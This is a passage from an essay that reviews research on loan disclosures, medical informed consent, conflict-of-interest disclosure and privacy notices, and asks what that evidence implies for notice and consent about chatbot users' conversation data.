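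The disclosure on monthly statements showed how long a customer would take to clear the balance by making minimum payments, and what that would cost in total. It also showed the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months. The share of account holders paying roughly that amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 5.3 per cent.

Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether these people had been paying less or more before. To find the largest possible benefit, they assumed that all of them had been paying nothing. Each would save $24 a year in interest. Since only 0.4 per cent of accounts changed, the average saving across all accounts is about ten cents a year, or $57 million a year across the country.

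The limits on fees saved borrowers an average of $22.58 per account, or $11.9 billion a year nationally, about 200 times the most the disclosure could have saved. Borrowers with low credit scores saved the most, at $57.69 per account. Critics had predicted that banks would recover the money by raising interest rates or lending less, but the researchers found no sign of either. Their estimates for low-score borrowers are too imprecise to exclude a partial recovery, but they rule out banks recovering more than about 60 per cent of the lost fees through interest.

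The comparison is a little unfair to disclosure. Many customers banked online and would have seen the new information only if they opened a PDF of their statement, so a more visible version might have done better. The limits also weren't all outright bans, since banks could still charge a fee for exceeding the credit limit if the customer had explicitly agreed to it in advance. Customers who did nothing paid no such fee, and this rule accounted for more than half the saving for low-score borrowers.

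The law generally capped late fees at $25, or $35 for a customer who had also paid late in the previous six months. Many banks had been charging about $40. Customers did not need to know about the cap to benefit from it.

### The payday envelopes

Loan disclosure has had a clear success in payday lending, so Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, was too sweeping in describing Truth in Lending as "half a century of failure". Jotwell presented the Mexican trial as a test of modern, psychologically informed disclosure.

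In 2008 Bertrand and Morse ran an experiment at 77 stores of a national payday chain. Staff handed borrowers their cash in an envelope, as usual, but on some days the envelope carried one of three printed messages:

- **Annual rates.** The payday loan's APR of 443 per cent, beside rates of 16 per cent for a credit card, 18 per cent for a car loan and 10 per cent for a subprime mortgage.
- **Dollars.** The fees for borrowing $300, rising from $45 for two weeks to $270 for three months, beside $2.50 to $15 on a credit card.
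- **Renewals.** A simple chart of how many times people typically renew a payday loan before paying it back.

The researchers then followed 1,441 borrowers through the lender's records for about four months. In a given pay period, 54 per cent of those who received a plain envelope borrowed again. The dollar message lowered that by 5.9 percentage points, or about 11 per cent. It also reduced the average amount borrowed per pay period by $55, compared with $38 for the message on annual rates and $28 for the one on renewals. Only the dollar message consistently reduced the likelihood of borrowing at all.

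Only about a fifth of the borrowers staff approached agreed to take part, and some may have gone to a competing lender afterwards. But the effect was just as large in the few stores with little or no competition nearby, so switching probably doesn't explain it. *Disclosure 2.5*, a 2013 post on the blog Credit Slips, raised a larger doubt about whether the result would hold outside an experiment, because the trial had held the lender's behaviour fixed. If a law required such messages, lenders might obscure them or change their prices.

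Texas had already passed such a law, which from January 2012 required payday lenders to give customers a form combining all three messages before every loan. Wang and Burke (2021) studied the results in *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas*, using loan records from several lenders to compare Texas with states whose rules had not changed. Over the first six months, the form reduced the amount that payday customers borrowed by 13 per cent. Almost all of the fall came from people taking fewer loans rather than smaller ones, and prices stayed the same. They found no sign that the effect faded as borrowers got used to the form.

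This is strong evidence, because a state-wide law with many reluctant lenders produced about the same effect as an experiment with one cooperative lender. The main complication is that Texas also began licensing payday lenders that month. Wang and Burke think licensing is unlikely to have caused the fall, because every lender in their data received a licence and store closures accounted for none of it.

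Austin and Dallas went further than the state by limiting each loan to a fifth of the borrower's gross monthly income and requiring borrowers to repay a quarter of the original sum at each renewal. Lenders ignored these rules until the cities began enforcing them in May and June 2012. Lending then fell by 61 per cent in Austin and 44 per cent in Dallas.

Less lending does not necessarily leave people better off. Someone who needs a car repaired to keep a job may be right to pay $45 for a loan, and a loan limit could prevent that. Studies disagree on whether payday loans help or harm borrowers, and *Regulation on the Margins* (Skiba, Blasinsky and Anders) describes the evidence on regulating them as conflicting too. Disclosure has an advantage over the cities' limits here, because the customers who stopped borrowing after reading the form chose to stop.

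### What made the difference

Wang and Burke contrast their result with six studies from 2010 to 2020, which they cite for the usual view that disclosures have small effects on prices and borrowing. The payday messages differed from most other disclosures. They concerned a simple product and corrected a specific mistake, treating a repeated fee as a single one. They also reached people in the shop as they considered the loan, and people could act on the information simply by not borrowing.

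Putting the cost in dollars helped. In the experiment, the dollar message worked better than the one about annual rates, and the Texas data are consistent with this. Customers paid monthly cut their borrowing by about 17 per cent, compared with 9 to 11 per cent for those paid more often. Monthly customers face a lower APR, because the same fee covers a longer loan, but they are more likely to stay in debt for a whole year. The total cost of staying in debt therefore probably influenced them more than the rate did.

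But showing a cost in dollars isn't enough by itself to change behavior. The statements required by the CARD Act also showed the total dollar cost of slow repayment, and hardly anyone changed what they paid. One likely reason is that cardholders had already spent the money and needed spare cash to act on the information, whereas payday customers faced a new choice every couple of weeks. No experiment has varied the wording, timing and ease of acting separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

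Even the most effective message, the dollar envelope, left most borrowing behaviour unchanged. About 48 per cent of the borrowers who received it still took out a loan in a typical pay period.

### A confidence has no price

The person with the headaches could not receive an equivalent of the dollar envelope. A payday lender knows that six fees of $45 come to $270, but OpenAI cannot put a dollar figure on the harm from telling ChatGPT about a sick mother-in-law. That harm depends on who reads the message, what else the company learns and what somebody later does with it. Most people may suffer no harm, while a few could lose a job or a marriage.

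Companies could publish other numbers, such as the share of conversations that contractors read in the past year. These would be useful, but they are more like the chart of typical renewals than the list of dollar fees, because they describe what usually happens to other people and users must work out what that means for them. The renewals chart reduced borrowing by about half as much as the list of dollar fees did.

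Notices are also harder to time for chatbots than for loans. Borrowers know when they are taking on a debt, but someone talking to a chatbot may begin by asking about a painkiller and mention their marriage twenty minutes later, without ever deciding to disclose anything. A notice at sign-up comes months too early, and one before every message would soon become tiresome. People do return to chatbots, as payday customers return to lenders, so a notice could still influence what they say next time. But holding back would get them worse advice, whereas a payday customer saves $45 by declining another loan.

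The evidence on fee limits may carry over better to chatbots. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a limit on one charge can lower customers' total costs only if competition is imperfect and customers don't fully notice the charge. Both conditions plausibly hold for chatbots, since a few companies dominate the market and users rarely see how those companies use their chats. However, the banks made money from cardholders and could absorb the lost fees, whereas a chatbot company might respond to a limit on data use by offering less for free.

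A few choices inside a chatbot resemble taking out a loan. For example, a line beside ChatGPT's thumbs-down button could remind people who have opted out of training that clicking the button may let OpenAI train on that conversation anyway. They would read the line while deciding whether to click, and could avoid the consequence by not clicking.

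## What informed consent in medicine has achieved

Patients have an advantage over borrowers, because a trained person usually explains the decision and answers questions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider still list informed consent, loan terms and standard contracts as their three leading examples of mandated disclosure. A doctor treating a man with prostate cancer, for example, is legally expected to describe surgery, radiation, chemotherapy and the option of watching the tumour. If patients are confused after such conversations, chatbot users are unlikely to learn more from a settings page.

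### Permission and a better decision

Informed consent is meant to secure the patient's permission and to help the patient decide well, which takes information. Except in an emergency, a surgeon who operates without that permission commits battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without consent, even if the operation succeeds.

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a US appeals court considered the case of a 19-year-old who became paralysed after a back operation. His surgeon had not mentioned the risk of paralysis, which was about 1 per cent. The court held that doctors must disclose the risks a reasonable person would probably think important. Courts in many states instead judge disclosure by what doctors customarily tell patients. To win damages under the *Canterbury* rule, a patient must also show that a reasonable person who knew the risk would have refused the treatment.

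Medical research has its own rules, which go back to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) lists five elements of consent. The person must be free from pressure, be capable of deciding, receive the relevant information, understand it, and then decide.

Consent can let patients refuse treatment without keeping them informed of all its risks. Someone who agrees to have their appendix out knows that a surgeon will cut them open, and can say no, even if they forget the risk of infection ten minutes later.

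### What trial participants understand

Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies that had tested people in clinical trials, or the parents of children in them.

| What participants had to grasp | Share who did |
|---|---|
| They could leave at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The possible benefits | 74.0% |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% |
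| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Their information would stay confidential | 66.2% |
| Whether they could get other treatment if they left | 64.1% |
| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| The treatment might not work | 62.4% |
| At least one risk, which they had to name | 54.9% |
| Some people would get a placebo (a dummy treatment) | 53.3% |
| Chance decided who got which treatment | 52.1% |

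A majority of participants understood each item, which is far better than one would expect of a privacy policy. But a quarter did not know they could leave the study, and a third did not understand that the researchers would keep their information confidential. Actual understanding may be lower, because participants did better on several items when they could pick from a list of answers than when they answered in their own words. Critically ill patients were less likely to understand the nature of the study, its benefits or its confidentiality rules.

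These results did not improve over 30 years, despite new international guidelines and many attempts to improve consent. Tam and colleagues suggest that trials may have become harder to explain, that researchers may not have tried hard enough, or that understanding may already be as high as it can get. Their data may also have been too limited to detect a small improvement.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies that used written questionnaires. Depending on the study, between 10 and 96 per cent of participants understood that their treatment would be chosen at random. Their conclusion that only a small minority understood this is harsher than their table suggests, since in most of the studies about half or more did.

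More worryingly, patients can overestimate how much they have understood, which leaves them with no reason to ask questions. In an Argentine study of 105 rheumatology patients, 51 per cent rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14 per cent scored high when tested. More than 80 per cent recalled reading the whole consent form.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska expect consent to ordinary treatment to be no better than consent to trials, because researchers probably explain trials more thoroughly than busy doctors explain routine care. A survey at a cancer centre, *Any progress in informed consenting for cancer treatment?*, gives this some support. Seven per cent of the patients did not know the goal of their treatment, and most of those were receiving palliative care, which eases symptoms without aiming at a cure. Another 18 per cent were partly unclear about the goal. Although 75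 per cent thought the doctor had presented the chances and risks well, 43 per cent said nobody had discussed alternatives with them.

### Simpler forms and longer conversations

Tam and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which better consent forms and longer discussions significantly improved understanding, while multimedia presentations did not.

The clinicians interviewed for *Informed Consent in Clinical Studies Involving Human Participants* complained that consent documents were too long and that language experts had rated many of them as written for someone entering university. Patients in Germany often have a day or more to think before they sign, but the clinicians said patients rarely spend that time studying the documents.

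Decision aids are more ambitious. These leaflets, videos or websites cover one specific choice, such as whether to have a knee replaced, and help people work out which benefits and harms matter most to them. The latest review of them by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), which covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. In these trials, the aids raised knowledge by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and people who used one were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. Using an aid during a consultation made it only a minute and a half longer.

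That is a success for disclosure, and a larger one than most loan disclosures have achieved. But many clinics stop using the aids when the trial ends, because they lack money or the doctors disagree with the content.

### Knowing more and choosing differently

The effect on decisions is less certain. In the 2024 review, people with a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their informed values, or about 19 more people in every 100. Cochrane's public summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, reports only moderate confidence in that figure because only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to it. The usual measure counts a choice as a good match only if the person is well informed, so part of the improvement may be the gain in knowledge counted a second time.

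Reviews have also examined whether decision aids change what people choose. In the previous edition, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) found that the aids reduced the number of people choosing major elective surgery by about 14 per cent, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The aids also reduced the number choosing a common screening test for prostate cancer by 12 per cent, but made little difference to choices about most other tests. Cheng, Bansback and colleagues (2023), in *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries*, pooled 58 trials and found a small gain in knowledge but practically no change in how many people chose the more invasive treatment.

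An unchanged total doesn't prove that the aids failed, because they exist to help people choose, not to reduce operations. Some patients may have decided against surgery while others decided in favour of it. But Cheng and colleagues found no effect on outcomes such as quality of life either, and the 2024 review found no difference in regret.

*Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge* reports a trial in ten American cancer clinics in which only 44 per cent of the patients in the decision-aid group looked at the aid. The group as a whole knew no more than patients receiving usual care but felt better informed, and this held even after the researchers accounted for who had reviewed any information. The offer of information seems to have reassured patients without adding to their knowledge.

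Decision aids also work only when there is a specific decision to make. A chatbot company could write a good aid for the training switch, which is a single choice with a few consequences. Writing one for what to reveal over months of conversation would be much harder.

### When advisers admit a conflict of interest

Doctors sometimes have a financial interest in what they recommend, for example because a drug company pays them as consultants. The usual remedy is to tell the patient, who can then discount the advice. Several experiments suggest that disclosing the interest can leave the patient worse off.

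Cain's Carnegie Mellon University dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment he ran with George Loewenstein and Don Moore. The 147 students were either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from a metre away, and earned more for accuracy. Advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and gave estimators a suggested value.

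Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and in half of those cases a note in large type under the suggestion disclosed this. The jars held $18.16 on average:

| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion |
|---|---|
| Accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 |

Advisers tended to undervalue the coins, so it is better to compare their suggestions with their own private estimates. The suggestions were $3.32 above those estimates when the conflict of interest was hidden and more than $7 above when it was disclosed. Estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for this difference. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, report that estimators earned less and advisers earned more when the conflict was disclosed. An experiment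 with house prices gave similar results.

Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice. They may also feel less obliged to be fair once the listener has been warned, an effect called moral licensing. The evidence for moral licensing is stronger. In a follow-up study, people judged misleading advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure, whereas a test of the first explanation found that some advisers toned their advice down.

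Listeners find it hard to ignore a number they have heard. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students answered questions about quantities such as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Their answers shifted towards the suggestion. Warning them that somebody had chosen it to mislead them, and in which direction, had no significant effect.

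Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice games for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the chooser took the worse game. When such an adviser recommended that game, 52 per cent of choosers followed the advice if they did not know about the conflict of interest, and 81 per cent did if the adviser had disclosed it.

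The choosers who knew of the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. But refusing the advice would now have looked like accusing the adviser, or like being unwilling to do the adviser a favour. Fewer people followed the bad advice when they could decide in private, had time to think, or heard the disclosure quietly from someone other than the adviser.

Something similar may happen in hospitals. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, studied surgeons who told patients that surgeons tend to favour surgery. University of Utah Health's *When doctors admit bias patients are more likely trust them* (2016) reports figures from transcripts of consultations with 219 men who had prostate cancer. Of the 35 whose surgeon acknowledged the bias, 25 chose surgery, compared with 47 of the other 184. The surgeons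 were not randomly assigned to disclose, so they may have disclosed more often to men whom surgery suited. They also recommended surgery more strongly when they disclosed, which fits the coin-jar results but makes it hard to separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the stronger recommendation.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have reputations to protect, listeners can punish them, or professional norms are strong. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. A doctor who consults for a drug company usually believes in its drug, and a patient who does badly on it can't tell whether bias was to blame. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the point is sound for medicine, where the best treatment is often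 uncertain.

The pressure to comply may be weaker with a chatbot, since few people worry about insulting one. Moral licensing could still affect the people who run it. A manager who knows that a help page mentions human review may feel freer to let contractors read more chats, although these experiments tested individual advisers, not companies.

### Protections that do not depend on the form

A woman in a cancer trial may believe that her doctor chose her drug, when in fact it was assigned by chance. The consent process has then failed her, because she might have refused had she understood. But an ethics committee had to judge whether the trial's risks were reasonable and approve it before anyone showed her the consent form. Her doctor needs a licence, which the authorities can take away. She can sue if the doctor treats her negligently, and professional secrecy covers what she says about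 her illness. These protections apply even if she signed the form without reading it.

The form cannot remove these protections either. US federal research rules forbid consent forms that make participants give up their legal rights or release researchers from liability for negligence. California's Supreme Court set a similar limit for ordinary care in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). A Los Angeles hospital had made a patient sign away his right to sue for negligence before it would admit him, and the court refused to enforce the agreement.

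In 1972 the public learned that government doctors had for decades left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis to study the disease. Congress responded in 1974 with a law requiring ethics review boards at institutions that received federal money for research on people. The Privacy Act, passed the same year, did not cover private companies.

None of these safeguards is reliable by itself. Most patients injured by negligence never sue, and a committee can approve a bad trial. But the safeguards fail for different reasons, so a patient who misunderstands a form usually still has some protection.

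The person with the headaches has much less protection. Apart from the Federal Trade Commission and some state privacy laws, they have mainly OpenAI's own policy, which applies even if they misread it or never open it.

### Is medicine a fair comparison?

A defender of notice and consent could object that we can learn little about consent to data use from medicine because the two are too different. Patients are ill and frightened, and placebos and random assignment are strange ideas. A notice such as "Our staff may read this chat" is far simpler, and a wrong choice about it is less likely to be fatal.

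That is partly right, because the results for random assignment are a poor guide to how well people would understand a plain sentence about human review. The right to leave a trial is a better comparison, since it can also be explained briefly and simply. Yet a quarter of participants did not understand it, even after a process designed to inform them. Many people who confide in chatbots are ill and frightened too.

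The objection also weakens a common-sense argument for data consent, that if a signature is good enough for surgery, it must be good enough for a chat log. Surgical patients have other safeguards besides the signature, so whatever success medical consent has had cannot show that consent would protect chatbot users who lack those safeguards.

The comparison is most useful for permission, the less demanding of the two aims. A patient can refuse an operation without understanding statistics, because everyone knows what a surgeon is about to do, and the surgeon cannot treat silence as consent. A chatbot user sees nothing when the company selects a conversation for training, and an opt-out setting treats the user's silence as consent. A company could fix much of this by asking users one plain question before its staff read their chats or it trains on them.

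Consent for AI assistants would also have to let people refuse without penalty. Under the federal research rules, someone who declines to join a trial, or leaves one, must not lose any benefit they are otherwise entitled to, but a Gemini user who refuses to let their chats be used for training loses their saved history.

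## Whether privacy policies and consent screens change behaviour

A patient who doesn't understand a consent form can at least ask the doctor, but most people who open a chatbot have only the privacy policy, which can inform them only if they read it.

In 2008, McDonald and Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* that reading privacy policies would take the average user 244 hours a year. They counted the words in the policies of 75 popular sites and found a median of 2,514. They assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute, typical for people with a high-school education, and estimated from audience data that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year.

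2,514 words ÷ 250 words a minute = about 10 minutes a policy

10 minutes × 1,462 sites ÷ 60 = about 244 hours a year

That is 40 minutes a day, or about 30 eight-hour working days a year. Ben-Shahar (2017), in *The Failure of Transparency*, told Congress it would take 76 days of full-time reading, which overstates the time by a factor of about two and a half.

Skimming saves less time than one might expect. McDonald and Cranor timed people looking for a company's street address, which always came near the end of the policy, and estimated that skimming takes 6.3 minutes a policy, or 154 hours a year. People who answered several questions about a policy of roughly 2,500 words typically took 23 or 24 minutes, more than twice as long as reading it straight through.

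The number of sites is the weakest figure in the calculation, because nobody had measured it over a whole year, so the researchers extrapolated from weekly and monthly data. Their estimate in hours is more reliable than their estimate that this reading would cost the nation $781 billion, because nearly four-fifths of that cost comes from valuing time at work at twice the average wage.

### The same sum for chatbots

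Reading privacy policies should be more manageable for chatbot users, because most people use only a few chatbots. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies, up to August 2025, for *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*. The reading times below use the same speed of 250 words a minute.

| Company | Average length in words | Minutes to read | Versions found |
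|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2,797 | 11.2 | 22 since February 2021 |
| Anthropic | 3,768 | 15.1 | 13 since February 2023 |
| DeepSeek | 3,625 | 14.5 | 7 since November 2023 |
| xAI | 5,646 | 22.6 | 9 since November 2023 |

Someone who uses ChatGPT, Claude and Grok could therefore read all three policies in about 49 minutes. That is tedious but possible, so the argument that nobody has time to read the policies is much weaker for chatbots than for the web as a whole.

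Privacy policies are hard to understand. The median policy in 2025 had a reading grade of 15.74, which is based on word and sentence length and corresponds to the later years of university. About three-quarters of sentences contained at least one vague word such as "might" or "sometimes". Some of this vagueness may be honest, since Tao and colleagues point out that companies find it hard to be precise about systems that behave unpredictably. But it can still leave a careful reader not knowing what the company will do.

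The main policy is also only part of what users would have to read. Anthropic, for example, had 24 privacy-related help articles as well. OpenAI published a new version of its policy about every two and a half months, so someone who read it once would soon be out of date.

### What people do instead

Few people, even experts, consistently read online terms. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a review of research on online terms, cites a survey of 144 computer security professionals in which fewer than 11 per cent said they always read the privacy policies of websites they visited. It also cites Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, who used American households' browsing records rather than self-reports and found that only one or two of every thousand people shopping for software opened the licence agreement.

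*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018) found that many people skip privacy policies, even though these concern their own data. The researchers invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop, and about three-quarters skipped its privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would have taken about half an hour to read. The terms of service let NameDrop pass users' data to employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Only about 2 per cent of the students raised either point when asked about their concerns.

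The students may have assumed that nothing their university showed them could do much harm, and no court would enforce the clause about the child. But they also missed the sharing of data with employers, which was a realistic threat.

Getting people to read more might not help. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes an experiment in which Strahilevitz and Kugler showed 1,441 Americans extracts from Facebook's and Google's privacy policies. The extracts covered Facebook's use of facial recognition and Google's automated analysis of emails. Some people read old wording that had been criticised as too vague to explain the practices, while others read newer, explicit wording.

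The participants appeared to read closely, but the wording made no measurable difference to their answers. Many believed they had agreed to practices they considered highly intrusive, even when the text was vague. Strahilevitz's explanation is that lawyers look at the language, while other people rely on what they already believe about companies. If so, a clearer sentence about human review might not make the person with the headaches feel that they had a decision to make, because they may already assume that OpenAI can do what it likes.

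### A clear notice about intimate questions

In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested whether simpler notices work when people reveal something intimate. Their online survey, run by a market research firm, asked people about their risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases.

Before answering, each person saw one of six versions of a privacy notice or, in the control group, a blank screen. Every notice said that the researchers would sell the answers, give them to insurance companies and take little care to keep them secure. The notices differed in how closely they followed the usual advice on clear writing, such as using informative titles, concrete examples, active language and a readable font. One version followed all the advice and another followed none. Ben-Shahar and Chilton also tested a warning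 box, similar to the nutrition label on food, that listed only the practices people would least expect.

The simpler formats had little or no effect on how well people understood the notice, how much they revealed or what privacy rights they thought they had. "People were very pleased with our policy," Chilton told a conference, according to the University of Chicago Law School, but people who had seen a blank screen were also satisfied.

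Ben-Shahar had already published a book arguing that disclosure fails, so readers might distrust a result that agreed with him. He and Chilton therefore circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data, to show colleagues that they hadn't designed the argument around the findings.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton have described their result more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract of an early version, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Ben-Shahar & Chilton Study Finds Simplifying Privacy Disclosures Doesn’t Help*, they concluded that none of the techniques helped. In the published article, they allow for a small effect. Ben-Shahar went further in his testimony to Congress, calling disclosure rules "entirely ineffective" in every area of consumer protection, but the Texas payday form is a clear counterexample to that claim.

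The experiment is also an imperfect guide to how chatbot users behave. People who answer surveys for a research firm are used to clicking through introductory screens, and they may doubt that anyone will connect the answers to them. A ChatGPT user has more to lose, because they have an account, often in their own name. But the person with the headaches has a stronger reason to carry on, because they want advice and the survey offered none. I expect a notice shown before the conversation to be no more effective with them than it was in the survey.

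### Timing and the feeling of control

A privacy notice can change what people disclose, but the effect can wear off within seconds. In *Sleights of Privacy* (2013), Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues asked students to create profiles for a campus networking site. Some students read a notice saying that only other students would see their answers, while others read that teaching staff would see them too. Those who expected staff to see their answers revealed less when the questions came immediately after the notice, but the difference disappeared after a 15-second delay.

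This was a single experiment with students, so it does not establish 15 seconds as a general limit on how long a warning's effect lasts. It does strengthen the case against relying on a notice at sign-up. A warning during the chat would at least avoid the delay.

In another experiment, Adjerid and colleagues found that people judge a privacy notice by comparing it with the previous one. Participants revealed more if protection had improved since an earlier survey and less if it had worsened, even when both groups now had the same protection. A chatbot company could therefore make people more open by slightly improving a poor policy, even if it still protected them less than its rivals did.

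Settings that give people more control can make them less careful. Brandimarte and colleagues (2010) ran three experiments in which students decided how much to reveal about themselves. The researchers varied how much control students felt they had over the publication of their answers. Students revealed more when they felt in control, even though this control did not change who could see or use the information afterwards.

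ChatGPT's training switch could have a similar effect. A user who turns it off opts out of training, but OpenAI's staff may still read the conversation to investigate abuse. If the switch makes the user feel that the whole conversation is private, they may tell ChatGPT more than they would have without it. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to state beside the switch what it doesn't control, though not to remove it.

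### Thinking about privacy at all

In a group of experiments, Leslie John, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein found that people admitted more in a casual-looking survey with a cartoon devil than in an official-looking one. The casual design no longer had this effect when people first had to pick out fraudulent emails, a task that reminded them of online risks.

Reassuring people about privacy can make them disclose less. Schneier's *Privacy Salience and Social Networking Sites* describes an experiment by the same three researchers that asked students questions such as whether they had ever cheated in an exam. Half first had to sign a consent warning, and some also received a promise of confidentiality. Among those who had signed the warning, the promise made students less willing to reveal personal information. It seems to have reminded them that there was something to worry about.

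Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues (2017), in *Now that you mention it*, found much the same with information about companies. People disclosed less after reading about privacy, even when what they read was favourable, than when privacy wasn't mentioned.

These experiments show that notices can change behaviour, contrary to Ben-Shahar's strongest claims. However, people seem to react more to the subject of privacy than to the notice's content. That helps if the aim is general caution, but much less if the aim is to help people choose between chatbots, because a notice from a company that protects its users well may deter people as much as one from a company that doesn't.

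It may also explain why chatbot companies have little reason to mention privacy during a conversation. Users might become less open with a careful company that gave them an honest reminder, a loss that a careless company would avoid by staying silent.

### Choosing not to know

People who ignore privacy notices may still care about privacy. Svirsky (2025) found that participants would give up nearly an hour's wages to avoid sharing their Facebook profile. He then offered people a choice between a 50-cent bonus and no bonus. One of the two options also meant sharing their profile, and they could click a button to find out which, at no cost and with no delay. But 56 per cent didn't click, and only 40 per cent kept their profile private.

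Cofone (2026) argues in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* that it isn't inconsistent for people to say they value privacy and then give it away, because they usually can't tell what risks a disclosure carries. He concludes that the law should reduce this uncertainty and let people revisit old disclosures when new risks appear, for instance through a right to have data erased.

That is persuasive for chat logs, whose risks are unclear. But most of Svirsky's participants chose not to remove their uncertainty, though they could have done so with one click. Similarly, a person who wants help tonight may prefer not to know who will read their message, because knowing would force them to choose between the advice and their privacy. Better information alone would not solve that problem.

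### Labels that changed what people bought

Simpler formats have done better when people were comparing products, though early results were discouraging. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* tested three formats on 749 people, using policies from six companies, and found that none of the formats let them reliably understand the companies' practices. In *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), Kelley, Cesca and colleagues put policies into a fixed table modelled on nutrition labels, then tested the table and shorter versions of it on 764 people. Readers found information faster and more accurately than with ordinary policies.

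Tsai, Egelman and colleagues then tested whether such information affects what people buy. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011), participants used a search engine that could show a simple privacy rating beside each shop. They bought batteries and a sex toy with their own cards, so they had to give real personal details. When the ratings were easy to see, people tended to buy from shops with better privacy, and they paid roughly 60 cents extra for products costing about $15.

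This is probably the best evidence for privacy labels, since people spent real money. It also fits the lending evidence, because shoppers saw a short comparison while choosing and could act on it by clicking on a different shop. Sixty cents is a modest sum, but it shows that at least some people will pay for privacy if they can see what they are getting.

A chatbot label could work the same way if the products differed. It could compare how long companies keep chats, or whether users who refuse training lose their chat history. It would do little about training by default, since all the large American developers appear to do it. A label would also need an independent author or strict rules. Waldman (2018) warns that the visual design of a privacy policy can lead people into risky choices, and a company could use an attractive label to make poor protection look good.

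The Behavioural Insights Team tested less ambitious changes in six online experiments for the British government in 2018. Telling people how long a policy would take to read roughly doubled the share who opened it, and presenting the main terms as questions and answers improved understanding by about a third. Companies could adopt these changes quickly and cheaply. But the experiments measured whether people opened and understood a policy, and Strahilevitz and Kugler's results suggest that people can read one without changing their minds about what they have accepted.

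Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 65 papers on labels, icons, layered notices and similar designs in *A Scoping Review and Guidelines on Privacy Policy's Visualization*. They concluded that users' understanding remains low despite decades of work and that companies rarely adopt the designs. Adoption is rare partly because companies that earn money from data have little reason to add labels that might discourage people from providing it.

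### What consent banners measure

European websites generally need consent before they track visitors for advertising, so most show a banner asking for it. This lets researchers study consent on a very large scale.

In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues varied the cookie banner on a German shopping site and recorded how more than 80,000 visitors responded. Visitors were most likely to respond to a banner in the lower left of the screen. More accepted tracking when the banner offered a simple yes or no than when it asked about each category of cookie or each company separately. Highlighting the "accept" button or ticking the boxes in advance also increased acceptance.

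*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent banners from the five most popular suppliers on British websites. Dark patterns are interface designs that impair the user's choice, for example by making it harder to refuse than to accept. Only 11.8 per cent of the sites met the minimum conditions the researchers drew from European law, which included making refusal as easy as acceptance and leaving boxes unticked.

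The researchers then showed different consent banners to 40 people as they browsed. Moving the "reject" button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the banner sat at the edge of the page or blocked the page.

The group of 40 was small, but Utz and colleagues found large effects of design among tens of thousands of ordinary visitors. If one button can change the answers of about a fifth of people, the consent rate reflects the banner's design much more than what visitors want. A chatbot company that reports that most users agreed to training should therefore also have to show the screen on which they agreed.

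Given these results, regulators can require a "reject" button on the first screen, the same size and colour as "accept", and check that it is there. This would make refusing easier, but it wouldn't make people better informed, because someone can click "reject" without thinking about the question, just because it is the nearest button.

Equal buttons would not reduce the number of banners either. One remedy is Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that automatically sends the user's refusal to each website. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues object in *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) that Chrome and Safari do not offer it, and that a single signal cannot express different wishes for different sites. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed because few companies respected it and nothing forced them to.

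An automatic signal would suit some chatbot settings. For example, a person could use it to refuse training on their conversations across all the assistants they use, without repeating the choice for each one. It couldn't be used to set which parts of a conversation are too private for a contractor to see, because that depends on what the person says.

### Software that reads the policy

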